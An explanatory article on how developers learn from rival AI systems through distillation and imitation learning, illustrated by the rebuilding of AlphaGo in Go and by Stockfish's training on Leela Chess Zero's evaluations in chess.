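# How Rival Developers Learn from the Play and Outputs of Advanced AI Systems

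## What a rival can learn from a system it does not own

Outsiders can learn something about an AI system whenever they can see it work. They may be able to study its public games, buy access to its answers, or read a research paper on how its maker built it. Rival developers use this information to build their own systems, some of which equal or beat the original. Developers of Go and chess programs have done this for years, and American and Chinese makers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, now argue over the practice.

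Suppose a chess program beats every opponent, and two developers want to match it. One has the records of its games, while the other can submit any position to the program and record its answer. The first developer sees which moves the program played, but only in positions that came up in its games, which are mostly positions that strong players reach. The second can submit positions in which a weaker program blunders, and may also learn how the stronger program rated the moves it did not play.

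### Five channels

Rivals learn from a system through five channels. Each usually reveals more than the one above it in this list.

- Proof that a thing can be done. A public success shows rivals that a goal is within reach, though not how to reach it. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in March 2016, experts had thought such play at least ten years away, according to Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and machine learning.
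- A published method. A paper gives the design, and the rival supplies the engineering and the compute, meaning the computer processing that training takes. Plaat describes games research as a field whose members release algorithms and code, so that a reader without Google's machines can still build a working self-learning program.
- Records of play. These show what the system did in each situation it met. For a language model, the equivalent is a collection of its past answers.
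- Query access. The rival chooses the questions. The reply may be a bare move or sentence, or it may come with scores and probabilities.
- Code or weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model without limit, read every probability it computes and alter it.

The order is not strict. A good paper may be more useful than a million game records to a laboratory with plenty of compute, and much less useful to one without it.

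### How a game-playing system works, and how to rate it

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next move. It is usually a neural network, which typically gives each legal move a probability. Search means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies of itself, so its developer doesn't need anyone else's games.

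These parts matter to a copier because a game record shows only their combined result. If the champion found a move by searching thousands of continuations, a student network without search has to find the same move in one pass.

Players' strength is usually measured in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their results. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, a player who is d points ahead has

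expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a lead of 100 Elo points has an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points raises that to about 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, and they are meaningful only among players who face the same opponents. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of its chess networks earned a rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess and 2299 against other programs there.

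### Copying moves and copying probabilities

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce the recorded actions of another player or system. Let s be a position, a the move that the teacher played, and q(a | s) the probability that the student gives to that move. The usual imitation loss, the number that training pushes down, is the average over all recorded moves of

−log q(a | s)

The loss is zero if the student gives the recorded move a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

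Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. In the form that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, made standard, the student sees the teacher's whole set of probabilities p(a | s). Its loss on one position is a sum over every possible move a:

−Σ p(a | s) log q(a | s)

The two losses have the same target. If the teacher picks its moves at random according to p, the imitation loss averages out to the distillation loss over enough examples, but imitation needs more examples. Suppose the teacher gives one move 60% and another 40%. A single record shows only the move it picked, so the student would need around a hundred records of that position to estimate the 60% to within about five points. The full probabilities give the exact figure in one record. But positions seldom repeat. *Transcendence*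 (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that most positions between move 16 and the endgame occurred only once in its Lichess data.

The small probabilities are also useful because their ratios carry information about which things resemble each other. Hinton and colleagues point out that an image recognition model may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. The method brings out these ratios by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. This flattens the distribution and gives unlikely answers more influence on training.

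"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of this kind of learning on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 with ordinary training, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities. In a further trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single setting, its overall bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

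*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) calculates how much a rival gains from each kind of reply in a simple case with S possible questions, A possible answers and n examples. If the teacher returns only its answer, the student's worst-case error shrinks like √(SA/n). If the teacher adds the probability of the answer it gave, the error shrinks like SA/n, and with the probabilities of all possible answers it shrinks like S/n. For 100 chess positions with 30 legal moves each and a target error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the student would need 300,000 examples with bare answers, 30,000 with one probability attached, or 1,000 with all of them. The calculation assumes that nothing learned about one position helps with another, which is untrue of neural networks, so the ranking of the three kinds of reply is a more reliable guide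 than the number of examples.

Companies have been revealing less of the probabilities their models compute. Zhao and Zhu noted in 2023 that anyone could read the full probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-2, that an early service for GPT-3 returned the probability of each word it produced, and that the service for GPT-4 returned only text. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, explains that what people now call distillation of a commercial model is mostly training on its written answers, because the sellers do not expose what the technical method needs.

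A chess experiment directly measured how much the extra information helps. Ruoss and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate positions from a million human games, then trained three small networks of the same size. The first learned Stockfish's preferred move in each position, the second learned its estimate of the chance of winning from each position, and the third learned its estimate of the chance of winning after each legal move. The networks then played each other. The table gives their Elo ratings relative to the first network.

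| What the network learned from Stockfish | Same number of games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred move | 0 | 0 |
| The value of the position | +257 | +264 |
| The value of every legal move | +492 | +252 |

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 257-point lead is expected to score about 81%, and one with a 492-point lead about 94%. With equal numbers of examples, both kinds of value beat bare moves by about the same margin. The further gain in the middle column comes from having more examples, since asking about every legal move yields roughly 30 times as many from the same games.

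The network that copied moves was only slightly worse at finding Stockfish's top move, choosing it in 56.7% of test positions, against 58.5% for the network that learned position values. The likely explanation is that a network that has learned values tends to choose something nearly as good when it misses the top move, while one that has seen only the best move cannot tell a decent alternative from a blunder.

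The three networks are an imperfect match for the two developers, because all three learned from positions in human games that Stockfish had to evaluate. A developer with only the champion's own games would probably do worse than the weakest network in the table. Querying Stockfish also takes a lot of computing time. The largest version of the dataset holds 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take Stockfish about 8,864 days if run one after another.

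### Compounding error

A student that agrees with its teacher 99% of the time is still likely to make an error during a game or a flight, because each is a long chain of decisions. With a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of completing a 100-step task without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

A student's moves determine which positions it meets next. After a mistake, these may be unlike any in the teacher's records, which leads to more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. If the student errs at a rate e per step in the teacher's own positions, the total damage over T steps can be up to order eT².

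*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. If a student errs with probability e at each step, the chance that its first error comes at step t is e(1−e)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it wastes the remaining T−t+1 steps. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the expected waste over all t is about 37 steps, compared with one for a student that recovers at once. At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the length from 100 steps to 200 raises the expected waste nearly fourfold, from about 5 steps to about 19.

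A rival that can query the expert system can keep its student model's mistakes from compounding as quickly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents a method called DAgger, in which the student plays, the expert labels each position the student reached with the move it would have made there, and the student trains on all the labels collected so far. The cycle then repeats. Over a game of T moves, the student's accumulated error grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided that the expert could recover from the student's mistakes. Old game records cannot replace these queries, because the positions that need labels are not known until the student has played.

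Language models have the same problem, since each word they write becomes part of the context for the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares training on a teacher's finished answers to watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will rarely reach. In the company's alternative, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every word. *On-Policy Distillation* cites figures from the developers of the Chinese model Qwen3, in which a student trained on a teacher's finished answers scored 55.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Having the teacher grade the student's own answers raised the score to 74.4% and took 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning from the same start reached 67.6% and took 17,920 hours. But the teacher has to return its probability for each word the student wrote, so the method suits a company's own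 models, or models with public weights, far better than a competitor's closed one.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the student's shortfall from pure copying need grow only in proportion to the task's length, not its square. This holds when the student is trained with the logarithmic loss given above and the teacher always makes the same choice in the same situation. Without further assumptions, questioning the teacher cannot improve on that. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow as they lengthened the task. The proof also assumes that the student's network can represent the teacher's policy exactly, which a rival with a smaller network or poorer information cannot count on. Foster and colleagues still expect questioning to help often in practice, for reasons that current theory is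 too coarse to capture.

Physical control is harder to copy than board game play. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, a copy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent this. This is a worst case, but it is one reason not to apply conclusions from chess directly to vehicles and aircraft.

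### How a student can pass its teacher

A student can still outperform its teacher by averaging out the teacher's mistakes, adding more search, or continuing with its own reinforcement learning.

Averaging can remove a player's mistakes when they are scattered. If a player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random, a student that learns those frequencies and always plays the most frequent move will find the best move every time. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on Lichess games, training separate networks on players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. When the networks nearly always chose their most probable move, those limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The advantage disappeared when they drew moves at random from the learned probabilities, which fits the theory that a plain mixture of players cannot beat the best of them.

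The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Its training data was less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same is not true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. Averaging does not remove mistakes that all the players share. A rival copying a single consistent champion can therefore expect little from this method. The researchers describe their result as the removal of errors, with no evidence of new ideas.

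Search can add much more. Ruoss and colleagues rated two self-taught chess programs with and without it. DeepMind's AlphaZero scored 1777 when it played its policy network's first choice, and 2470 when it ran 400 simulated continuations per move. The open-source Leela Chess Zero rose from 2292 to 2858. Both networks learned from self-play, so these figures don't measure how well a copy would perform, but a developer who has copied a policy can add search in the same way. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues distilled from Stockfish used no search and scored 2299, well below Stockfish's 2711. Search requires a way to predict what each action leads to, which the rules of chess provide and a battlefield does not.

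Reinforcement learning does not need a teacher, because the reward comes from winning the game or solving the problem. Copying still helps, since a student that already plays reasonably well finds rewarded actions much sooner than one that starts from nothing. In the Qwen3 figures, reinforcement learning raised the copied model's score by more than 12 points, but further training from a stronger teacher raised it more with a tenth of the compute. It may therefore be better to keep copying while a better teacher is available, and a developer's own reinforcement learning matters most once there is nobody ahead to copy. According to Interconnects, most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's own attempts, which another company's model cannot do for it.

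## Go: how rivals rebuilt AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. A game has too many possible continuations for a computer to check them all, and before AlphaGo the best programs played like strong amateurs. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind published the design in the journal *Nature* on 28 January 2016, and in March the program beat Lee Sedol 4–1. By May 2018, programs from Tencent and Facebook and a Chinese program called Golaxy could all beat top professionals. The methods that rivals have described came largely from DeepMind's papers. There seems to be no documented case of a rival program training on AlphaGo's own games.

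### Fine Art

The version of AlphaGo described in the *Nature* paper had two neural networks. Its policy network suggested moves and was trained first on human experts' games, then through self-play. Its value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A search used the policy network to choose which moves to examine and the value network to help evaluate the resulting positions.

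Tencent, a Chinese internet company, began work almost at once. Liu Yongsheng, who led its team, told the technology news site Synced in March 2017 that a Tencent vice-president had asked him on 28 January 2016, the day of the *Nature* paper, whether he could build a Go program. Liu spent the Chinese New Year holiday reading about the subject and had a first demo on 4 March, five days before the Lee Sedol match began. The demo played at about 5 kyu, an intermediate amateur level. By the end of June the program, which Tencent later named Fine Art, had passed amateur 6 dan, an advanced level. On 23 August it beat its first professional on Fox Go, Tencent's online Go server. In November it split two games with Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, and beat South Korea's number one, Park Junghwan, five games to one.

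On 19 March 2017 Fine Art won the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo with 30 entrants, by beating Japan's DeepZenGo in the final. DeepZenGo and the French program Crazy Stone had won seven of the earlier cups between them. Liu said both had added neural networks in the past year and become much stronger, so Tencent's rivals had also changed course after AlphaGo. Liu's team had 13 people.

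Liu also described where the parts of Fine Art came from:

- The *Nature* paper supplied the overall architecture, which he said "more or less follows" AlphaGo's. Fine Art had a policy network, a value network and the same kind of search.
- Human game records and self-play supplied the training data.
- Professional players supplied criticism. Once ordinary players could no longer beat the program, the team found it hard to judge its strength or see its faults. Luo Xihe, a professional of the top rank, served as a training partner, and strong players went through its games to find mistakes and explain them.
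- Tencent's engineers made the value network more accurate and found better ways to generate self-play games. Liu said that Fine Art was much better than many other programs at capturing races, in which two groups of stones each try to capture the other first.

This is a company's account of its own product, but the dates support its main point. The team had a working program before Lee Sedol played AlphaGo, so it cannot have started from those games.

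Fine Art had not caught up with AlphaGo by then. From mid-February 2017, Fine Art won about 90% of its games on Fox Go against national and world champions. An improved AlphaGo, playing online under the name Master, had just beaten top professionals 60 times in a row. A program with a 90% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row about once in 550 attempts. DeepMind reportedly declined an invitation to the UEC Cup, so the two programs did not meet there.

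### How AlphaGo Zero trains itself

DeepMind's next paper gave rivals a simpler and stronger method. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It used no human games, and a single network did the work of the earlier two. Its training is a loop:

1. The network starts with random weights. For any position it returns a probability P for each move and a value v, its estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
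2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which are imagined lines of play from the current position. At every step of a simulation it picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value that the search has found so far after that move, and U is a bonus for moves it has seldom tried.
3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move on the path.
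4. After the last simulation, the program counts how often it tried each move. These counts give a new set of probabilities, π, from which it picks the move to play.
5. When the game ends, the program labels each position z = 1 if the player to move went on to win, and z = −1 otherwise.
6. The network trains to predict both π and z. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, its loss is (z − v)² − Σ π log P.
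7. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

The formula for the bonus is

U = c × P × √(tries of all moves) / (1 + tries of this move)

where c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has tried moves from a position 100 times. A favourite with P = 0.30 and 60 tries gets a bonus of about 0.07, while a neglected move with P = 0.05 and no tries gets 0.75. The search will try the neglected move next unless the favourite's average value is at least 0.68 higher.

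The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone, so π is a better set of probabilities than P. The second part of the loss is the distillation loss from the previous section, with the program's own search as the teacher.

After three days and 4.9 million self-play games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat Master by 89 games to 11. This network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, so a rival who perfectly copied its first choices but didn't use search would still have been rated more than 2,000 points lower than the full system.

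Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play. In another experiment, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Readers of the paper could therefore skip the designs that DeepMind had tried and dropped.

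### What the papers left out

DeepMind released neither the code nor the weights. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, the programmer behind Leela Zero, rebuilt the network's architecture almost immediately. The day after DeepMind's paper was published, he estimated how long it would take to train the weights in *Zero performance*, a message to a computer Go mailing list (Pascutto, 2017). His consumer graphics card needed about 9.3 seconds for one self-play move, so 29 million games of about 200 moves each would take roughly 1,700 years.

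The paper did not state how many machines generated DeepMind's games, and Pascutto asked the list to tell him his estimate was wrong by a factor of 100. Another member pointed to a report that DeepMind had used thousands of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Pascutto proposed sharing the work among volunteers, and others suggested starting with a smaller network. The resulting project, Leela Zero, took more than a year to reach the top level, according to the trading firm Jane Street.

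Other rebuilds followed in 2018. Tencent released PhoenixGo, an open-source program. In May, American Go E-Journal's *Golaxy, ELF OpenGo and Fine Art carry on AlphaGo's pioneering work* (2018) reported that Golaxy had beaten Ke Jie, and that Golaxy's chairman said it could reach AlphaGo's level with far fewer games. It also reported that Facebook's ELF OpenGo was 14–0 against four of the world's top 30 players. ELF OpenGo finished at 20–0, using a network Facebook had trained in April, six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper.

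Facebook's researchers also recorded what they had to work out for themselves. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) compares their settings with those published for AlphaGo Zero and its successor, AlphaZero, which DeepMind first described in December 2017. Neither system's papers gave the constant c in the formula above, so the team tried 0.5, 1.5 and 5, and 1.5 did clearly best.

A second missing number was the "virtual loss". When many processors search at once, the program temporarily counts a loss against any move that one of them is examining, so that the others examine different moves. The team set this value to 1. With 0.1, the program won only 22% of its games against the standard version, and with 2 it won 32%.

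Some problems appeared only during training. Early on, the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the games lost variety. The team corrected this by training on equal numbers of wins for each colour. In another run, they accidentally gave the move-prediction part of the loss about 1/362 of its proper weight, and progress became very slow at amateur dan level.

Facebook's team at first followed AlphaGo Zero's practice of stopping to test each new network. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the newest network. When Facebook's team made the same change, they generated self-play games more than five times as fast. In a 12-hour comparison on small networks, the AlphaZero method beat the older one 100–0.

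Facebook had the staff and hardware to run the experiments, so none of these gaps stopped it. Tian and colleagues judged their network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size. DeepMind kept the AlphaGo Zero weights private, so nobody outside the company could check this with a match.

### The falling cost

Facebook's rebuild was not cheap. David Wu, who wrote the open-source program KataGo, compared the main training runs. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives these figures, in which a GPU is a graphics processor:

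| Training run | Processors generating games | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | About 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

ELF OpenGo trained for 16 days, but the team took its final network from slightly before the end of the run. Facebook estimated that each of its GPUs did about half the work of one of AlphaGo Zero's TPUs, so ELF OpenGo's training compute was close to AlphaZero's. KataGo used about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's compute and beat it in 239 of 400 games when both searched equally far.

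Wu started KataGo as a personal project inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and his employer, Jane Street, later helped with the computing. To find out which changes mattered, he removed them one at a time in training runs of about two days. The table shows how much longer training took to reach the same strength without each change.

| Change in KataGo | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and the owner of each point on the board | 1.65 times as long |
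| Giving the network summaries of the whole board | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 |
| Searching fully on only some of the moves | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the failures from the training data | 1.25 |

The first change helps because a win or a loss provides very little information about a whole game. If AlphaZero loses after misjudging one corner, its network learns only that it lost, whereas KataGo's network also learns which points it misjudged.

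A Go network needs many finished games to learn to predict winners, and these can be played quickly and slightly less accurately, but it needs long searches to learn better moves. KataGo dealt with this conflict by running a full search on only a quarter of its turns and playing the rest quickly. It recorded only the fully searched positions for training.

The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu thinks they understate the benefit, because several of the changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended, and he attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. KataGo also started with a small network and enlarged it in stages, which probably explains another part of the difference. By Wu's estimate, each evaluation by the first network took about 1/24 as much compute as one by the last, and KataGo used the full-sized network only from the eighth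 day.

By this stage rivals were learning from one another as well as from DeepMind. Wu followed Leela Zero in growing the network and Darkforest, an earlier Facebook program, in predicting the opponent's reply. Another team had already tried predicting scores and ownership, using human games. The Go-specific inputs mark ladders, long chains of forced captures that human beginners learn early. AlphaGo Zero had been slow to learn ladders, and ELF OpenGo, which used the same method, never fully mastered them. KataGo also had a serious weakness, which a later section covers.

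### AlphaGo's published games

DeepMind did publish games, and professionals studied them closely, as a later section describes. The *AlphaGo* page of CWI, a Dutch research institute, lists 216 games, 101 of them self-play. The others include the matches against Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, Master's 60 online wins, and 40 games between versions of AlphaGo.

The 216 published games are far too few to train a strong network. At around 220 moves each, they contain about 47,500 positions, enough to fill 23 of the 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions used in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. The games also record only the moves and the result, not the search probabilities π that the network learns from in step 6.

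In their own accounts, the developers describe using other data. Liu names human game records and self-play, Tian and colleagues describe training without outside games, and Wu states that KataGo used no pre-existing data. Golaxy's methods are harder to assess because Wu knew of no publication describing them.

Master played about half of its 60 games on Fox Go, Tencent's own server, in early January 2017. Tencent certainly had those games, and the team behind its program Fine Art may well have studied them. After an update in February, Fine Art won ten games in a row against Ke Jie, Quartz reported. But thirty of Master's games could at most have provided ideas or test positions, and Liu credited Fine Art's strength to new methods of reinforcement learning.

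A large collection of AlphaGo's games was valuable as training data, but only DeepMind had one. At the Ke Jie match in May 2017, the project's lead researcher, David Silver, said that Master had trained entirely on self-play games by earlier versions of AlphaGo, according to Okun, who reported from the event. Silver explained that AlphaGo had become so strong that its own games were the best data available. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives a slightly different history, in which Master's training started from human games.

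Leela Zero did learn from a rival's play. Facebook released the weights of ELF OpenGo, which had beaten Leela Zero by 980 games to 18, a gap of about 700 Elo points. The network ran in Leela Zero's software, so the volunteers could generate as many new games as their computers allowed, with the search probabilities that AlphaGo's published records lacked. Wu reports that Leela Zero used data from ELF OpenGo's networks at various points and probably learned faster as a result.

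### KataGo's public data

KataGo's developers have also made their training data public. Volunteers have been generating games for its current run since November 2020. By late 2026, 1,520 people had contributed more than 106 million training games, according to KataGo's website. In one recent day they added about 57,000. At that rate, they matched the number of published AlphaGo games, 216, every five or six minutes.

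Outsiders use this data to build stronger networks, and some contribute them to the project. In March 2026 a contributor known as hzy released a strong new network, trained mostly on KataGo's public games with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The company ZhiziGo sponsored the work. In April hzy and ZhiziGo released a larger network along with the extra data used to train it. KataGo started using that network to generate its own self-play games, so its later networks have learned partly from an outsider's improvement on KataGo. In August the project began switching to transformers, the type of network used in language models, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer.

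A single researcher can now do much of what once took a company. Jang's *AutoGo* describes a rebuild of AlphaGo in which Anthropic's Claude runs the experiments under human direction. The rebuild's best network won 77% of its games against the large KataGo network from April, a lead of about 210 Elo points. KataGo's developers estimate that doubling a program's speed adds 150 to 250 points, so the margin depends heavily on how much search each side gets.

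In *Eric Jang*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang says that a job that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented compute. He advises newcomers not to start from random play. They can train first on human games, as Tencent did, or on games that an open-source program plays against itself. Tencent did not have the second option in 2016, when no open-source program played at professional level.

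## Chess: an engine trained on its rival's judgments

The open-source program Stockfish is the strongest chess engine in the world by most measures. Since 2021 its developers have trained it on evaluations from its main rival, Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer rebuild of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Stockfish has won every championship final between the two since then. This approach differs from that of rивal developers in Go, who mostly worked from DeepMind's papers. Stockfish's developers also published test results that give a rough idea of how much Leela's evaluations helped.

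### From AlphaZero to Leela

AlphaZero used much the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero. Its chess version learned from 44 million games against itself, and in 2017 DeepMind announced that it had beaten Stockfish decisively. Hartmann (2025) writes in *Beyond Stockfish and Leela* that enthusiasts almost immediately began building an open-source version from DeepMind's description and pseudocode. One of them was Gary Linscott, a leading Stockfish developer.

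Leela Chess Zero's developers did not have DeepMind's processors, so they relied on volunteers, as Leela Zero did in Go. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, each volunteer's computer downloads the latest network, runs games in which the network plays itself, and uploads those games to a server, which regularly sends out new weights.

The developers also extended DeepMind's design. *Road to Perfection* (Haque et al., 2021) describes one added output that predicts how much longer the game will last, and another that gives separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. It also explains that the developers trained Leela's tournament networks on the game records of other Leela networks, rather than directly through self-play. The tournament networks were stronger than the networks that had played those games.

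In February 2019, 14 months after DeepMind's announcement, Leela lost the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) to Stockfish by 50.5 points to 49.5. Leela won the title in two of the next three seasons. It also won a 200-game final on Chess.com, reported in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. By 2024, Leela with search was 388 Elo points above AlphaZero, the system it was built to reproduce, in the ratings by Ruoss and colleagues given earlier.

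### A small network for a fast search

Leela has a large network that needs graphics processors. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and examines far more positions. Its alpha-beta search skips any line of play that cannot change its choice of move. For example, if it has already found a safe move and then finds that one reply to a second move would win its queen, it can drop the second move without examining the other replies.

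At the end of each line of moves, the program scores the position to show who is ahead and by how much. Until August 2020, Stockfish computed this score using rules written by chess experts. It then adopted an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design Yu Nasu introduced in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

The first layer of an NNUE is large, but a move changes little of it. The layer adds up a list of numbers for each piece on its square. After an ordinary move, the program subtracts the list for the piece on its old square and adds the list for the new one, instead of adding up as many as 32 lists again. It recomputes only the small later layers in full. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021) describes the August 2021 version, in which the first layer produced 1,024 numbers for each side and the second produced 8. According to the Stockfish team,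 Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

Training works like this:

1. Take a position from a recorded game, along with the teacher's evaluation and the game's result z (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss).
2. Convert the evaluation into an expected score p between 0 and 1.
3. Blend the two into a target, t = λp + (1 − λ)z, where λ sets how much the teacher's opinion counts.
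4. Adjust the network so that its own expected score q moves closer to t. The loss is |t − q| raised to a chosen power, averaged over many positions.

*lightning module*, a file in the Stockfish project's training code, uses this scheme. Suppose Leela gives White an expected score of 0.70 in a game that ended in a draw. With λ at 0.8, the target is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. If the network predicts 0.60 and the power is 2, the loss for that position is (0.66 − 0.60)² = 0.0036. The August 2021 network trained first with λ at 1, which ignores game results, and then with λ at 0.8.

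The student network therefore learns to output one number per position instead of copying Leela's moves, and Stockfish's search finds the moves. The student's evaluation of a single position is almost certainly worse than Leela's, but Stockfish can evaluate far more positions in the same time.

### How much Leela's data helped

Stockfish's developers test each change by playing the new version against the old one. They often count game pairs, in which the two versions play the same opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. The table lists the main stages.

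| Date | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | First neural network, without Leela's data | About 90 Elo above the hand-written evaluation |
| 14 June 2021 | First standard network trained on Leela's data | About 3 Elo above the previous network |
| July 2021 (Stockfish 14) | Billions of positions evaluated by Leela mixed with billions evaluated by Stockfish; larger network; new training software | Won four times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 13 |
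| January 2026 (Stockfish 18) | More than 100 billion positions of Leela data; new network inputs; better search | Up to 46 Elo above Stockfish 17 |
| 2026 (Stockfish 19) | Hundreds of billions of positions, all re-evaluated by a Leela network; new network design and training methods | Up to 44 Elo above Stockfish 18 |

A 46-point lead means an expected score of about 57%. The last two gains are little help in estimating Leela's contribution, because the older versions had also trained on Leela's data and each release changed several things at once. Stockfish 18, for example, added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and its search now corrects evaluations using patterns it finds as it runs.

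The June 2021 change comes closest to a clean test of the value of Leela's data. According to the developers' note, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021), the new network gained 3.6 Elo (±3.3) in 10,000 fast games and 2.7 Elo (±2.4) in 10,000 slower ones. Those gains are tiny, but the old network came from ten months of work without Leela's data. The developers also admitted that they had forgotten to rescale the evaluations. A week later they replaced the new network with another, which had started from an earlier network's weights and been trained on two datasets in about equal parts, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210621-2116* (2021). By then, Leela's contribution could not be clearly separated from Stockfish's own.

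Comparing the networks with the old hand-written evaluation gives a looser estimate. According to Stockfish's wiki, as quoted in *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*, the hand-written evaluation was about 90 points weaker than the first network in 2020, and about 250 points weaker by the time the developers deleted it in August 2023. Better networks therefore added about 160 points in three years. That gain came from network design, training methods and Leela's data together, so the data may have been worth much more than 3 points, but probably not all 160.

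Leela's data is neither necessary for a strong engine nor enough to match Stockfish. Hartmann tested 16 engines in fast games on a single processor thread and noted where each got its training data. The engines trained on Leela's data ranged from Titan, at 3191, to Stockfish, at 3500, with Obsidian at 3400. PlentyChess, which used only its own data, reached 3373 and beat two of the engines that had used Leela's. Hartmann concluded that "what separates Stockfish is still search".

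The Stockfish team reported in 2021 that its new software could train a high-quality network in a couple of hours, and the June 2021 network was trained on a single graphics processor. Generating the games took more computation, but Leela's volunteers had already done that.

For Stockfish 19, the developers used a single strong Leela network to re-evaluate every training position, which they could do because Leela's weights are public. The earlier evaluations came from Leela networks of different sizes, which might rate the same position differently. A rival with only the game records could have used only the evaluations already in them.

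### Why the student wins

Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the championship finals Stockfish has won. These are its 100-game finals against Leela since mid-2020.

| Season | Dates | Stockfish wins | Draws | Leela wins | Stockfish's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | May–Jul 2020 | 23 | 61 | 16 | 53.5 |
| 19 | Aug–Oct 2020 | 18 | 73 | 9 | 54.5 |
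| 20 | Dec 2020–Feb 2021 | 14 | 78 | 8 | 53 |
| 21 | May–Aug 2021 | 19 | 74 | 7 | 56 |
| 23 | Aug–Nov 2022 | 27 | 63 | 10 | 58.5 |
| 24 | Feb–Apr 2023 | 20 | 64 | 16 | 52 |
| 25 | Aug–Oct 2023 | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52 |
| 26 | May–Jun 2024 | 31 | 52 | 17 | 57 |
| 27 | Oct 2024–Jan 2025 | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5 |
| 28 | Jun–Sep 2025 | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5 |

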